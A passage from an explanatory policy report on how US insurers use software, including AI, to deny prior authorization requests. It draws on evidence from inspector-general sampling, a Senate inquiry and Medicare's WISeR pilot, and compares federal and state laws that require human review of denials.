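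Checking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed, avoids this problem. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this in a 2022 report on 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Reviewers examined 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from one week in June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules and that insurers should have paid 18% of the denied claims. With samples that small, each figure could be off by four or five percentage points.

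This is the most direct evidence on whether required review stops wrongful denials. It shows that many got through, but not how many the reviewers caught, because the inspectors didn't look at requests that a doctor approved after software or a nurse had flagged them for denial.

If the 13% rate of wrong denials still held in 2023, about 416,000 of the 3.2 million denials were wrong. Appeals reversed about 307,000 denials, so for every reversal to have corrected a mistake, patients would have had to appeal at least three-quarters or so of the wrong denials. More likely, doctors often won appeals by sending records that were missing from the first request, or the share of wrong denials had risen since 2019.

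### Is AI to blame, or the insurer's policy?

People who argue that AI increased denials usually cite a US Senate inquiry. In October 2024 the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare denied rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company had begun using nH Predict in July 2019.

The timing fits, but it doesn't show that the software was the cause. An insurer that pays a company to shorten nursing home stays will probably deny more of them, whatever tools that company uses. The pandemic also makes 2020 a poor starting point, since many insurers relaxed their approval rules that year.

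No published study appears to have separated the effect of AI from that of the insurer's policy. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) write that AI could give patients faster access to care, but they describe the evidence of inappropriate denials as "concerning reports".

The UnitedHealth documents might help show whether the tool or company policy drove denials. The company uses nH Predict for skilled nursing facilities but says it doesn't use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. If denials rose equally at all three, company policy is the more likely explanation. If they rose mainly at nursing facilities, that would suggest the tool was the cause, although the company may also have had other reasons to target those stays.

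### What WISeR has shown so far

Medicare's WISeR pilot allows a better comparison because CMS introduced prior authorization in only six states. Levin-Scherz summarizes an October 2026 JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett that used electronic health records to measure how often doctors performed the targeted procedures.

| Procedures | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
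| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other procedures in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Procedures CMS planned to include but didn't | −2% | +5% |

Levin-Scherz estimates a reduction of about 15% for the injections and 20% for the other procedures in the pilot. The last row is a check on whether something else in the six states caused the drop. The gap in that row is much smaller and could be due to chance, so prior authorization probably caused most of the drop. The records also include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients was probably larger.

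The effect faded between the first and second quarters. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted to see, or patients may have put off procedures and had them later. Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the procedures that didn't happen would have helped anyone.

Their study measures the effect of requiring prior approval, not the effect of AI. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. An unnamed engineer told Think Global Health, for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, that AI plays little or no role in WISeR's decisions and that CMS employees make the final ones. That is hard to reconcile with a May 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, reported by Hanson, that CMS had effectively let the companies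 decide some claims.

Records obtained by EFF show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The contractors' clinicians may have been right to refuse many of these requests, since CMS chose procedures it thinks doctors overuse.

In Texas, contractors approved 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures are shares of all requests, contractors later approved 22 of every 38 requests they hadn't approved at first. This is the best sign so far that a physician's review can prevent denials, though new records from the patient's doctor may explain some of the later approvals.

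Review can also come too late to prevent harm. Senator Cantwell's office describes a man named Edgerly whose back pain was so severe that he couldn't drive or leave the house. WISeR refused him a steroid injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first applied. Under the program's rules, a clinician should have reviewed the refusal.

The pay cuts meant to discourage careless refusals are small. EFF found that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by 5% to 10%. A company facing the full 10% cut would still earn more if careless reviews increased its paid refusals by more than about 11% (1 / 0.90 ≈ 1.11).

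### What the law requires

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care as not medically necessary, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. CMS said in February 2024 guidance that insurers may use software to predict the length of a nursing home stay, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone and must first check the patient's condition.

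A separate federal rule took effect for most public plans in January 2026, as Undark (2026) reports. Insurers must answer an ordinary request within seven days and an urgent one within 72 hours. They must give a specific reason for a denial, but they don't have to say whether AI was involved. CMS can audit insurers, fine them or stop them from enrolling new members, but patients generally can't sue to enforce these rules. That helps explain why the cases against UnitedHealth and Humana rely on the wording of contracts.

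California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, was the first major state law on the subject. It applies to AI, algorithms and "other software" that insurers use to review whether care is necessary, so it should cover fixed rules as well as machine learning. The software may not deny, delay or change care on medical grounds, which only a licensed physician or other professional competent in the relevant field may do. Much of this was already law in California, and the patients suing Cigna rely on an older provision that requires a competent physician to make such denials.

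| Law | Who must decide on a denial | What insurers must disclose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | A professional with relevant expertise | Specific reason for the denial, to the patient | CMS audits, fines and enrollment bans |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed, competent professional | How they use and oversee the software, in written policies | State regulators' inspections and penalties |
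| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director using independent judgment | Nothing specific to AI | State insurance regulator |
| Maryland HB 820 | A person; AI may not deny care | Whether AI played a part in denials, to the regulator | Regulator's audits and penalties |
| Texas SB 815 | A person; no automated denial "wholly or partly" | Use of automated systems, when the regulator inspects | Regulator's audits and penalties |
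| Nebraska LB 77 | A person; AI can't be the sole basis | Use of AI, to patients, doctors and the regulator | State insurance regulator |

Texas has the strictest wording, but it is unclear whether "partly" covers a doctor who denies a request after reading only an AI summary.

Arizona's law, in effect since mid-2026, takes a different approach. The medical director must review each denial individually and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether AI, a fixed rule or a nurse. This addresses the problem in the Cigna case more directly, where the worry is that doctors didn't look at the claims. But none of the laws in the table, including Arizona's, sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would have to show that a doctor who signed hundreds of denials in an hour hadn't exercised judgment.

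State laws also don't cover a large share of patients. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, which is why courts dismissed some of the claims against UnitedHealth and why Humana's members gave up three of theirs. Another federal law, ERISA, shields health plans in which employers pay for their workers' care themselves from such laws, so the Texas law doesn't protect Texans in those plans. Most Americans with insurance through work are in plans of this kind.

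The federal government may weaken these laws further. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep them. His executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one. Arizona's law would probably be the hardest to challenge as an AI law, because it applies to denials whether or not the insurer used AI.

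### How the rules compare with what people told Pew

The six laws are closest to the view of the roughly 38% of Pew's respondents who would accept AI in claims decisions with human review. All six let software approve care, sort requests and prepare files for the person who decides, so none matches the view of the 46% who wanted no AI.

Even for the 38%, these laws only partly match Pew's question. They focus on denials, while the question made no exception for approvals. Most also cover only denials on medical grounds, so an insurer can often still reject a claim automatically because of a missing code, which leaves the patient with the same bill as a medical denial would.

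The laws do less about disclosure. Pew Research Center found that most people want their doctor to tell them about AI in their care, and they probably want at least as much disclosure from an insurer that might refuse to pay. Of the laws in the table, only Nebraska's clearly requires insurers to tell patients that they use AI. Rentsch's experience with Cigna suggests that a notice needs to explain what the software did, because its name alone may mean nothing to the patient.

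Regulators could learn more by asking insurers how often reviewing doctors overrule the software and checking a random sample of the denials, as the inspector general did. A low overrule rate wouldn't prove that the doctors were careless, because the software might usually be right. But if doctors almost never overruled it and 13% of the denials were still wrong, their review would be protecting very few patients from wrongful denials.
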